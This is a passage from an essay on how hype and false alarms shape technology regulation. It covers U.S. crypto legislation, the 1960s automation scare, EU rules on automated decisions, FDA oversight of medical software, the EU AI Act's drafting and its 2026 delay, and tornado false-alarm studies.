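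This inaction is the closest any case so far comes to regulatory fatigue, but much of it was deliberate. Senate Democrats largely believed that the SEC already had the power it needed, and in one week of June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges. Some senators also thought that a special law would make crypto respectable, and preferred to "let it burn". Sherrod Brown, the committee's chairman, had said in May 2022 that the industry's lobbyists made any protective law impossible, so his unwillingness to legislate predated FTX's collapse. The members who wanted a law kept trying. Senators Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Kirsten Gillibrand reintroduced their bill in 2023, and two House committee chairmen published a 162-page draft that June.

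The same belief helps to explain why the EU wrote a statute while U.S. regulators filed lawsuits. European authorities had concluded that their existing law did not cover most tokens, whereas Gensler had concluded that U.S. securities law did.

California offers better support for the crash theory. In September 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to license crypto companies, saying it was premature to put a licensing system into statute before federal action. Seven weeks later FTX went bankrupt. In October 2023 Newsom signed a similar bill by the same legislator, Timothy Grayson. The crash was probably not the only reason, since the expected federal action still had not come. Grayson also had a text ready when the governor changed his mind.

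### The GENIUS Act

Congress passed its first major crypto law during a boom. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, covers only stablecoins meant for payments. An issuer must hold a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and publish the make-up of its reserves each month. It may not pay interest to holders. If it goes bankrupt, holders get priority. Issuers with less than $10 billion of coins can choose state supervision. The act takes effect by January 18, 2027.

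The GENIUS Act both permits and restricts stablecoins, and its terms reflect earlier scares. Its reserve rule excludes coins like TerraUSD, which relied on a sister token instead of real assets. Both collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. The law also bars a large technology company that is not mainly a financial business from issuing a stablecoin unless a committee of senior officials unanimously agrees. Facebook's abandoned Libra coin, another of the earlier scares, would have needed that approval.

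Earlier drafts also contributed to the speed. Members of both parties had been negotiating a stablecoin bill since 2022 and came close to a deal in July 2023 before the White House appeared to block it, according to Schwartz. The new sponsors introduced their bill in February 2025, and it became law in under six months. It failed its first procedural vote in May, 48 to 49, but the Senate passed a revised version in June, 68 to 30.

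### The market-structure bill

The bill to divide oversight of the rest of the market between the SEC and the CFTC has fared worse. The House passed a version in May 2024 that grew out of the 162-page draft, and in July 2025 it passed a successor, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, by 294 to 134. The Senate Banking Committee approved its own version by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*, from Senator Lummis's office. On September 15 the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed.

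The crypto bill had grown to more than 600 pages. It would give the CFTC most of the authority, which critics said the industry wanted in order to escape heavier scrutiny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Another dispute was over whether to ban senior officials, including Trump, from profiting from crypto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo*. Banks were also concerned about crypto companies moving into their business.

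In November, Lummis was still arguing that the revised text met Democrats' objections (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). The Senate has until January 3, 2027 to pass it. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects the bill to remain stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*). Until a law passes, the division of authority depends on the two agencies' decisions, which a later administration can reverse.

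### Money, elections and prices

The industry's campaign spending is an obvious alternative explanation for the change between 2023 and 2025. Fairshake, a political fund financed mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Brown in Ohio. He lost, and Scott, who had pleaded for questions about crypto a year earlier, took over the Banking Committee.

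It is hard to show that the money decided the race. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Kamala Harris lost by eleven, and the campaigns and outside groups together spent roughly half a billion dollars. The money may work better as a threat, since a senator who saw $40 million spent against Brown has a reason to cooperate with the industry. But Fairshake began 2026 with more than $190 million, and the market-structure bill still failed. Spending may have helped bring crypto bills to a vote, but it does not explain why only one passed. The stablecoin bill was narrower and reached the floor long before an election. The market-structure bill came up seven weeks before the midterms, when Democrats had little reason to give Trump a victory.

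The change of administration had the clearest effect. Bitcoin passed its old record in March 2024, so under Gerding's theory enforcement should have weakened that year, but Gensler's SEC kept suing crypto companies. The agency retreated after Trump took office in January 2025. It dropped its case against Coinbase within six weeks, and Trump chose Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, to lead it. Enforcement rose after a crash and then fell, which matches Coffee's curve, but the fall followed an election more closely than prices. The election and prices were not independent, since the boom had replenished the funds of the companies that paid for Fairshake.

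## Computing and AI waves before 2010

Bitcoin is less than 20 years old, so it is too early to tell which of the laws that followed its booms will last. Computing has a longer record. In the 1950s and 1960s people warned that automation would cause mass unemployment, and in the 1970s they warned that computers would take over officials' decisions. In the 1980s companies promised software that could match doctors and engineers. These claims were decades early, and lawmakers or regulators acted on all of them.

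### The automation scare of the 1960s

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1949 that automation would soon put huge numbers of people out of work. The 1950s were mostly prosperous, but unemployment did not return to its earlier level after the decade's recessions. In May 1961 it was 7.1%, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). That month President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining workers whose skills automation had made obsolete, and in March 1962 he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act. The act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-415* (1962), directed the labor secretary to spread information on preventing "undesirable manpower effects from automation".

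The evidence that automation had caused the unemployment was thin even then. Kremen, in *MDTA*, describes hearings in 1955 and 1960 at which witnesses from industry, government and engineering denied that it would do lasting harm, though some expected temporary job losses. Eli Ginzberg (1996), who chaired the programme's advisory committee, recalls in *MDTA and CETA* that Labor Department staff designed the courses for experienced workers displaced by machines, but noticed within a year that many applicants had very little schooling or skill. The programme turned to the poor and the young, and later to returning Vietnam veterans. The law allowed up to 52 weeks of training, according to the Richmond Fed, but Ginzberg says the average trainee got 22. Congress replaced the act with a broader one in 1973.

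Congress also created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment had already dropped to about 5%. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made them. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commissioners noted that output per hour worked had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. They thought the government could keep pace with such a rise by using taxes and spending to sustain demand, and they blamed the high unemployment since the Korean War on slow growth. In their view, new machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while the state of the economy determined how many were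 out of work and for how long.

Although the commissioners had largely dismissed the alarm, they still wanted the federal government to employ people who could not find work, guarantee every family a minimum income, make 14 years of schooling free and take over the employment offices run by the states. Congress has never done the last two. It did pay for public jobs, but only after President Nixon had vetoed one bill because he wanted no return to the "leaf-raking" jobs of the 1930s. He accepted 200,000 jobs in 1971, when the labor market was weaker and soldiers were coming home. Congress ended the program in the early 1980s.

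President Johnson called a minimum income worthy of further study, according to a 1966 press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* records that in January 1968 he gave the question to a new commission, chaired by the railway executive Ben Heineman. *Heineman Commission Proposal* attributes the referral partly to the administration's wish to postpone action until after that year's election. The commission recommended payments to all poor families in 1969. Nixon's smaller version passed the House twice and failed in the Senate. A 1972 law created a national minimum income only for elderly, blind and disabled people. President Carter's 1977 plan never left committee, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income’s moment in the sun*.

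A history republished by Bunk attributes the fate of the automation commission's proposals to "economic shifts and political caution." The economic shift is easier to document. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8% by the time the commissioners reported, after a tax cut and as Vietnam War spending rose. Regulatory fatigue is a poor explanation, because presidents kept sending income plans to Congress for a decade. But they presented the plans mainly as welfare reform, and automation was no longer part of the argument.

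The cry-wolf effect did appear among commentators. In *Automation*, the economist Yale Brozen (1966) recalled Wiener's forecast of "a decade or more of ruin and despair" and remarked that the ruin had been postponed by at least 17 years, yet "doom criers" still expected it soon. Brozen also wrote that many witnesses had repeated the forecast to a congressional committee in the mid-1950s. This is hard to reconcile with Kremen's account of what seem to be the same hearings. People who cite a false alarm as an argument may remember it as more unanimous than it was.

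The economist Wassily Leontief thought that the commission had answered the wrong question. Reviewing its report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he imagined a 1907 commission on the future of horses. It would have seen that the number of working horses had long been rising and predicted further growth, just before cars and tractors replaced them. No amount of government spending would have saved the horses' jobs. On this view, low unemployment in 1966 showed that the warning had the wrong date, but its reasoning could still be right. Leontief did not say when machines might replace human workers in the same way, so Congress could hardly have acted on his argument.

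### From a French database to German credit scores

In 1974 a newspaper revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identifying number. The scandal over the project, called SAFARI, led to France's data protection act of 1978. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces one of the act's clauses to the present. The government's draft barred courts and public bodies from leaving decisions entirely to a computer, and Parliament extended the ban to private companies. A Senate report mentioned American "crime coefficients" and warned that computers could encourage a "flight from responsibility". The databases already existed, but Djeffal finds that the fear of automated decisions concerned a future scenario.

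| Year | Text | Rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | French data protection act | No public or private decision judging a person's conduct may rest solely on an automated profile. Courts may not use such profiles at all. |
| 1995 | EU data protection directive, Article 15 | People have a right not to face significant decisions that rest solely on an automated evaluation of them, with exceptions for contracts and for laws that include safeguards. |
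| 2016 | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | The decision no longer has to evaluate the person. Explicit consent becomes an exception, and people can ask for human review and contest the result. |
| 2023 | EU Court of Justice, SCHUFA ruling | Calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. |

Bygrave (2000) found in *Minding the machine* that only Portugal and Spain had followed France with similar rules before the 1995 directive. In 1992, the European Commission still described the danger as one that "may become a major problem in future". EU legislators softened the French ban into a right with exceptions, partly because they accepted that some automated decisions were useful.

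Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards, because the right did not apply if any of its conditions failed. A company could say that its software had only advised an employee, or that the effect on the person was too small to matter. He argued that an employee's signature should not count as human involvement unless the employee had actually assessed the result. He also thought that fully automated decisions were still far from widespread, which is probably the main reason the rule rarely applied.

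France had trouble enforcing even the rest of its data law. Kayser-Bril's *France* cites a 2011 parliamentary review that found more than a quarter of police databases had never been legally authorised. The best-known French use of the clause on automated decisions came in 2017, 39 years after it passed, when the data protection authority ordered the higher education ministry to stop assigning university places by algorithm alone. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice read the equivalent rule narrowly in 2014. A woman had asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it calculated her score, and the judges held that a score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank still made the final choice.

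The rule was used much more after the GDPR took effect in 2018. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* drew on more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and official guidance documents. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber's employees had played little more than a symbolic role when the company blocked drivers for alleged fraud.

By then SCHUFA was back in court. A bank had refused a loan because of the applicant's score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data, which it regarded as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, reasoning that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. The court also settled an old academic dispute by reading Article 22 as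 a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In February 2025 it held, in an Austrian case, that people can demand an intelligible account of how their data produced the result.

The drafters anticipated the SCHUFA problem. In 1992 the European Commission used credit scoring as its example and suggested that a lender who received a bad score should wait for a "flesh and blood" study of the case. In 2014 the European Parliament wanted the GDPR to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. That wording would have covered most credit scores without a court ruling, but the member states did not accept it.

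This is the clearest case so far of a premature warning producing a ready-made framework. Judges in 2023 could apply a text that had been in EU law for 28 years, and legislators did not have to start from nothing when they wrote the EU AI Act, which treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. For decades, though, the original rule, a general one about a future practice, did little for Europeans with bad scores. A narrower American law, written for the lending practices of the time, worked sooner. It required lenders from the 1970s to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit.

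The European rule can also change. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 Parliament limited most of the restriction to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. That November the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the exception for contracts even where a human could have made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling covers only scores that lenders rely on heavily, so they can avoid it by giving scores less weight.

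### What the AI winters stopped

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress in AI research, usually after AI has failed to meet expectations. They place one in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that the neural networks of the day could not solve practical problems. Another followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Writing down what specialists know and keeping it up to date proved much harder than sellers had suggested.

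Research funding fell in both AI winters. Britain reduced its support for AI after a harsh 1973 review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the United States, Congress helped bring on the first winter with the Mansfield amendment of 1969, which limited the Defense Department, then the field's main sponsor, to research with a direct military purpose. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending soon afterwards.

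Laws that the winters stopped are much harder to find, because there were hardly any AI bills to abandon. Lawmakers kept passing laws on computers and personal data. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 and France passed its data law in 1978, both during the first winter. According to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's survey, most histories of AI show another winter lasting until 2010, and the 1995 directive came at its start. These laws dealt with databases and scoring systems that governments and companies were using whether or not researchers had money for AI.

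The expert-systems boom also helped produce a law that supported joint research. Japan announced a national project to develop AI computers in the early 1980s, and American companies responded by founding a joint research company. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such ventures. The law remained in force through the AI winter, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. The closest thing to AI regulation that disappeared during the winter was a draft US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy on medical software.

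### The FDA and medical software

Medicine was a prominent field for expert systems. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program, used several hundred rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind test on meningitis cases, specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford faculty, though doctors never used it in routine care. A 1976 federal law gave the FDA authority over devices intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it was unclear whether programs like MYCIN counted as devices.

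The FDA published a draft policy on computer products in September 1987. Under the draft, software would avoid most device regulation if it allowed "competent human intervention", meaning that a clinician could check its output before it affected a patient. The boom was one reason to act. Another was that faulty software in a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, had contributed to massive overdoses for six patients between 1985 and 1987.

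The FDA revised the draft in 1989, never finished it, and withdrew it in 2005. The agency explained that medical software had multiplied and become too varied for one general policy to cover, which is nearly the opposite of the regulatory fatigue the dates suggest. It had also kept regulating software where it saw a present danger, and in 1994 it told makers of blood bank programs that their products were devices. A lack of interest in expert systems may have made the general policy less urgent, but nobody has shown this.

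In 2011 the FDA promised new guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. It had published none by December 2016, when Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or published studies, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

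That last condition closely resembles the 1987 draft, but adds that the clinician must be able to see the reasoning. This suits expert systems such as MYCIN well, because a doctor could ask why the program had reached a conclusion and get a list of the rules it had used. A neural network with millions of learned numbers has no such list. An idea from the 1980s therefore became law just as machine learning was taking over medical AI. This might be lock-in, but the mismatch is useful because it keeps the least transparent programs under FDA review. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025.

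The FDA has changed its reading of the law more easily. Its final guidance of 2022, which followed drafts in 2017 and 2019, treated most programs that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options as devices. Companies complained that this penalised software for being clear. In January 2026 the agency replaced the guidance and said it would not enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. The FDA cannot change those conditions or extend the exemption beyond software for health professionals. Congress adopted that limit six years before ChatGPT's release. It mattered little for programs like MYCIN, which only doctors would have used, but it matters more now that the public can ask ChatGPT about their symptoms.

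## The EU AI Act: drafted before ChatGPT

The European Union's general law on AI came at a luckier moment than Congress's rule on medical software. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had not yet agreed on a text. They had time to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission had left out, and the Act passed in 2024. Two years later, they postponed the rules the Commission had originally proposed.

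### A resolution about robots

In February 2017, a year after a Google-owned program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on robots and AI. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague and describes humanity as on the threshold of a new industrial revolution. It cites rapid growth in robot sales and asks for a law to cover what was "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". On the day of the vote, the centre-right EPP Group issued a statement, *AI* (2017), subtitled "no longer a thing of the future".

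Members worried mostly about liability. If a robot learns from experience, a person it injures may be unable to show that its maker or owner did anything wrong. The resolution listed six solutions for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for the damage they caused. Members held that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being.

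The last suggestion attracted most of the criticism. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose it. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that they thought Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They also argued that a legal status modelled on a human's would give robots human rights, which RENFORCE Blog (2018) explains would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes a more practical problem, that the status would move responsibility from the manufacturer to the robot. A robot owns only what somebody gives it, so its maker could have used the status to limit victims' compensation.

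The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 Parliament called legal personality for AI unnecessary. Parliament's earlier resolution on the idea did little harm because it was not binding, so Parliament could drop the idea without repealing a law. Congress, by contrast, took six years to repeal its clause on model aircraft.

Some of the resolution's other ideas resemble parts of the later Act. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, a "black box" recording their decisions, and human control at all times. The Act has a public database of high-risk systems, automatic logs and human oversight. Many people had suggested such measures by 2021, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the Act took them from the resolution. The resolution's view of the technology is now outdated, because it required a "smart robot" to have at least some physical body, which would have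 excluded ChatGPT.

### From principles to a proposal

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to draft ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines, published in April 2019, were voluntary and set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry members had insisted on removing the term "red lines" for uses that should never be allowed, and called the result "ethics washing".

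Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She produced a discussion paper in that time, and the legislative proposal followed on April 21, 2021. The proposal turned much of the voluntary guidance into duties for high-risk systems and included bans on several practices, among them social scoring by governments, which Metzinger had wanted among the red lines.

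Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Accountability in AI* that AI had gone from principles to a legal proposal about twice as fast as data protection. They started from the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD issued its data protection principles in 1980, 15 years before the EU adopted its directive, and its AI principles in 2019, two years before the EU proposed the AI Act.

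The estimate is rough and depends on the starting date. The Commission proposed the data protection directive in 1990, ten years after the OECD's principles on the subject. Counting from the OECD's principles in each field, the AI proposal came five times as fast. Counting from 2016, it came twice as fast; 88% of the 84 sets of AI principles in a review that Percy and colleagues cite appeared after that year. The earliest set in that review, British principles for robotics, dates from 2011, and counting from then, the AI proposal was no faster.

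Hype is one explanation for the speed, and data protection law is another. By 2021 the EU had the GDPR as a model for a digital law that applied directly in every country, with national regulators, a European board and fines based on worldwide turnover. The GDPR also had a rule on automated decisions. Lawmakers had existing harms to deal with too. Percy and colleagues list racial bias in American health software and a Dutch welfare-fraud system, and observe that concern had moved from killer robots to software already in use.

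Percy and colleagues thought the pace raised the risk of ineffective regulation, because governments might overlook alternatives. Their worry was reasonable, although three of the four authors worked for Playtech, a gambling software company, and the paper recommends accreditation designed for each industry.

### Rules for uses

The 2021 proposal borrowed its structure from EU product safety law. It sorted AI systems by what people would use them for:

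- It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- It called others high-risk. These included safety parts in products such as medical devices, and uses listed in eight areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Makers of these systems had to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system was accurate before selling it.
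- It required some systems, including chatbots, to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.
- It left everything else, such as spam filters, alone.

This design suited the software of the time. A program that sorts job applications, for example, has a single purpose that its maker knows. The Commission could add high-risk uses without another act of Parliament, but only within the eight areas.

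A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can sort job applications, write poems and explain a blood test. The proposal based risk on a system's "intended purpose", which the maker defined. A company that released a model without naming a purpose would have had almost no duties. A small firm that built a hiring tool on that model would have had to meet all the requirements, including checks on training data it had never seen. Classifying every model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would have been no better, since the same rules would have covered a recipe assistant. Neither approach addressed dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks.

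The gap is harder to excuse because OpenAI had already released GPT-3, an earlier large language model that could do many tasks, in June 2020. Parliament had looked too far ahead in 2017, when it imagined physical robots. In 2021 the Commission concentrated on software already in use and missed models like GPT-3 that were about to spread.

### The rewriting after ChatGPT

National governments began to fill the draft's gap on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. France proposed duties for these systems in 2022, while it chaired the Council. On December 6, six days after ChatGPT's release, ministers agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission.

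ChatGPT made foundation models a much more prominent subject. In June 2023 Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a position that gave the makers of these models separate duties. The makers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, and those that made text and image generators would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with the leading American companies. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after three days of talks.

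According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the final Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Makers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Dickinson and Frazier's criticism of computing thresholds applies to this one, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

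### With and without the draft

The AI Act took four years and four months, from the Commission's discussion paper of February 2020 to the Act's adoption in June 2024. If the EU had started work only in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and moved at the same speed, it would have finished in April 2027. The European elections of June 2024 would have interrupted the work, and the new Commission, which soon made simplifying EU law a priority, might have proposed something much weaker, or nothing.

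That comparison probably exaggerates the draft's value, because the EU could have written a short law on general-purpose models alone, and short laws can pass quickly. The 2026 amendments took under eight months from proposal to signature. California passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, 19 months after a state legislator introduced his first bill on the subject.

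The 2021 proposal also saved time, although it contained almost nothing on what to require of a language model. It gave negotiators a legal basis, a system of fines and two institutions already in talks, and they added a new chapter to it. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The French rule on automated decisions was a different case, because its wording itself survived.

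The drawback was that the new chapter left the old categories in place. Under the Act, an employer who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may have changed its purpose to a high-risk one and taken on the duties of a manufacturer. The chatbot's maker can avoid those duties by excluding such uses. Legislators starting in 2023 would probably have given more of the responsibility to the company that trained the model, since only that company can test it thoroughly.

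On balance, the EU was better off having a draft when ChatGPT appeared, even a poorly suited one, because its negotiators could add to it and might never have finished a new one. This advantage depended on the law still being under negotiation. The Commission's timetable had allowed for the law to enter into force as early as the second half of 2022. If Parliament and the Council had kept to that timetable, they would have had to reopen a finished law.

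### The delay of the high-risk duties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. According to its press release *AI Act* (2026), the aim was "to prevent legal uncertainty". The amendments took effect in late July, days before the duties on listed uses would have begun.

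| Part of the Act | First drafted | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2021–2023 | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2022–2023 | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2021 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2021 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
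| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2026 | None | December 2026 |

The delay means that the AI Act's duties on listed uses will take longer to go from proposal to application than the GDPR, which took six years and four months. The duties would have taken five years and three months on the original schedule, and will now take about six years and seven months. The oldest part of the Act will also start well after the part that negotiators added at the end.

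### Why the duties came late

The official explanation is that the tools for compliance were not ready. The Act's requirements are general, for example that a system be appropriately accurate, and technical standards turn them into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) contains the drafting committee's schedule from September 2025, which moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were to begin. The committee expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. It blamed the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

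In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) let draft standards skip the final vote if national members had supported them in consultation, and called this exceptional and temporary. A standard on quality management took legal effect on October 14, 2026, 18 months after the first deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Standards also raise the question of who writes the rules, and on November 27 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of standards more open, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

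The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, also cites governments' lateness in setting up national authorities, and says the delays had made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a good reason for some postponement, because nobody could have followed standards that did not exist. Postponement was still a choice, since companies could have worked from the Act's own text, and the Commission had the power to write substitute specifications but had not done so in time.

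Late technical standards do not explain the rest of the package. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the Commission expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, a duty that needed no technical standard. The Commission also wanted to exempt some systems from registration. It called the amendments technical and carried out no separate impact assessment.

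Those parts look more like a response to business. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The Commission cited a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which argued that excessive regulation made European companies less competitive. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for those latest dates to become fixed start dates. Parliament and the Council agreed, which removed any chance of an earlier start.

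Yet lawmakers kept the duties on general-purpose models, which the largest American technology companies make. Those companies had the most money for lobbying, and removing these duties would have helped them most. European manufacturers did better, as machinery moved largely out of the Act and into its own safety law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over products already covered by safety law had held up the deal in April. Parliament and the Council also resisted some of the Commission's cuts, and kept a weaker duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

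Regulatory fatigue is the least convincing of the three explanations for the delay. Lawmakers reopened the Act within two years and added a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

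Fatigue is a more plausible explanation for the failure of the EU's AI liability rules, even though Parliament had wanted to start with liability in 2017. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. By then the main Act had passed, and few governments wanted a second negotiation. But lobbying against the directive and the new interest in simplification could also explain the withdrawal. The EU had also updated its general product liability law to cover software, starting with products sold from December 9, 2026.

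Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers should have fixed this. Lock-in may partly explain why they did not. The 2024 text was a delicate compromise, and with the August deadline approaching, it was much easier to agree on a new date than on new categories.

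### Whether hype weakened the Act

Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, objects to the delay. She argues in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (2026) that hype creates pressure to act at once, while law depends on slow procedure. She says politicians believe that AI means innovation, that innovation is always good and that regulation obstructs it, and picture Europe in a race with the United States and China. She also describes "epistemic capture", in which regulators depend on research by the companies they regulate because few outsiders can study the largest models. The failure of private standards bodies then held up a law that elected politicians had passed.

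Ruschemeier concedes that geopolitics, changing majorities and the economy also played a part, but offers no way to separate their effects from those of hype. The delay in the standards can be explained without hype. Epistemic capture should also have been strongest for general-purpose models, yet the Act's rules for them survived best. The argument is more persuasive as an explanation for the choice to combine a necessary delay with cuts unrelated to the standards.

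If hype weakened the Act, it did so through enthusiasm rather than disappointment with AI, since investment was still rising in 2025. Gerding described the same pattern in financial law, where governments relax rules during a boom.

The idea of a race does not always favour weaker rules. In a 2017 resolution, Parliament called on the EU to legislate early so that Europeans would not have to live with standards set by other countries. Eight years later, European politicians used the same fear of falling behind as a reason to postpone the AI Act.

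## What false alarms do to later warnings

Legislators who ignore a warning rarely say why, so legislative records are a poor place to look for the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have measured it more directly among people in storm-prone areas, because forecasters issue many warnings and anyone can check by the next morning whether the storm came.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the warned area at the stated time. This share, the false-alarm ratio, varies by county, so researchers can compare how people fare where false alarms are more and less common.

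Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter inferred behaviour from casualties and did not observe whether anyone took shelter.

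For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, always within about a month, to ask what people had done. They estimated that a county false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of a person taking any protective action by about 18%. Yet the people interviewed had little idea of the ratio. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a ratio above 50%. Their impression of the ratio had no significant effect on what they did.

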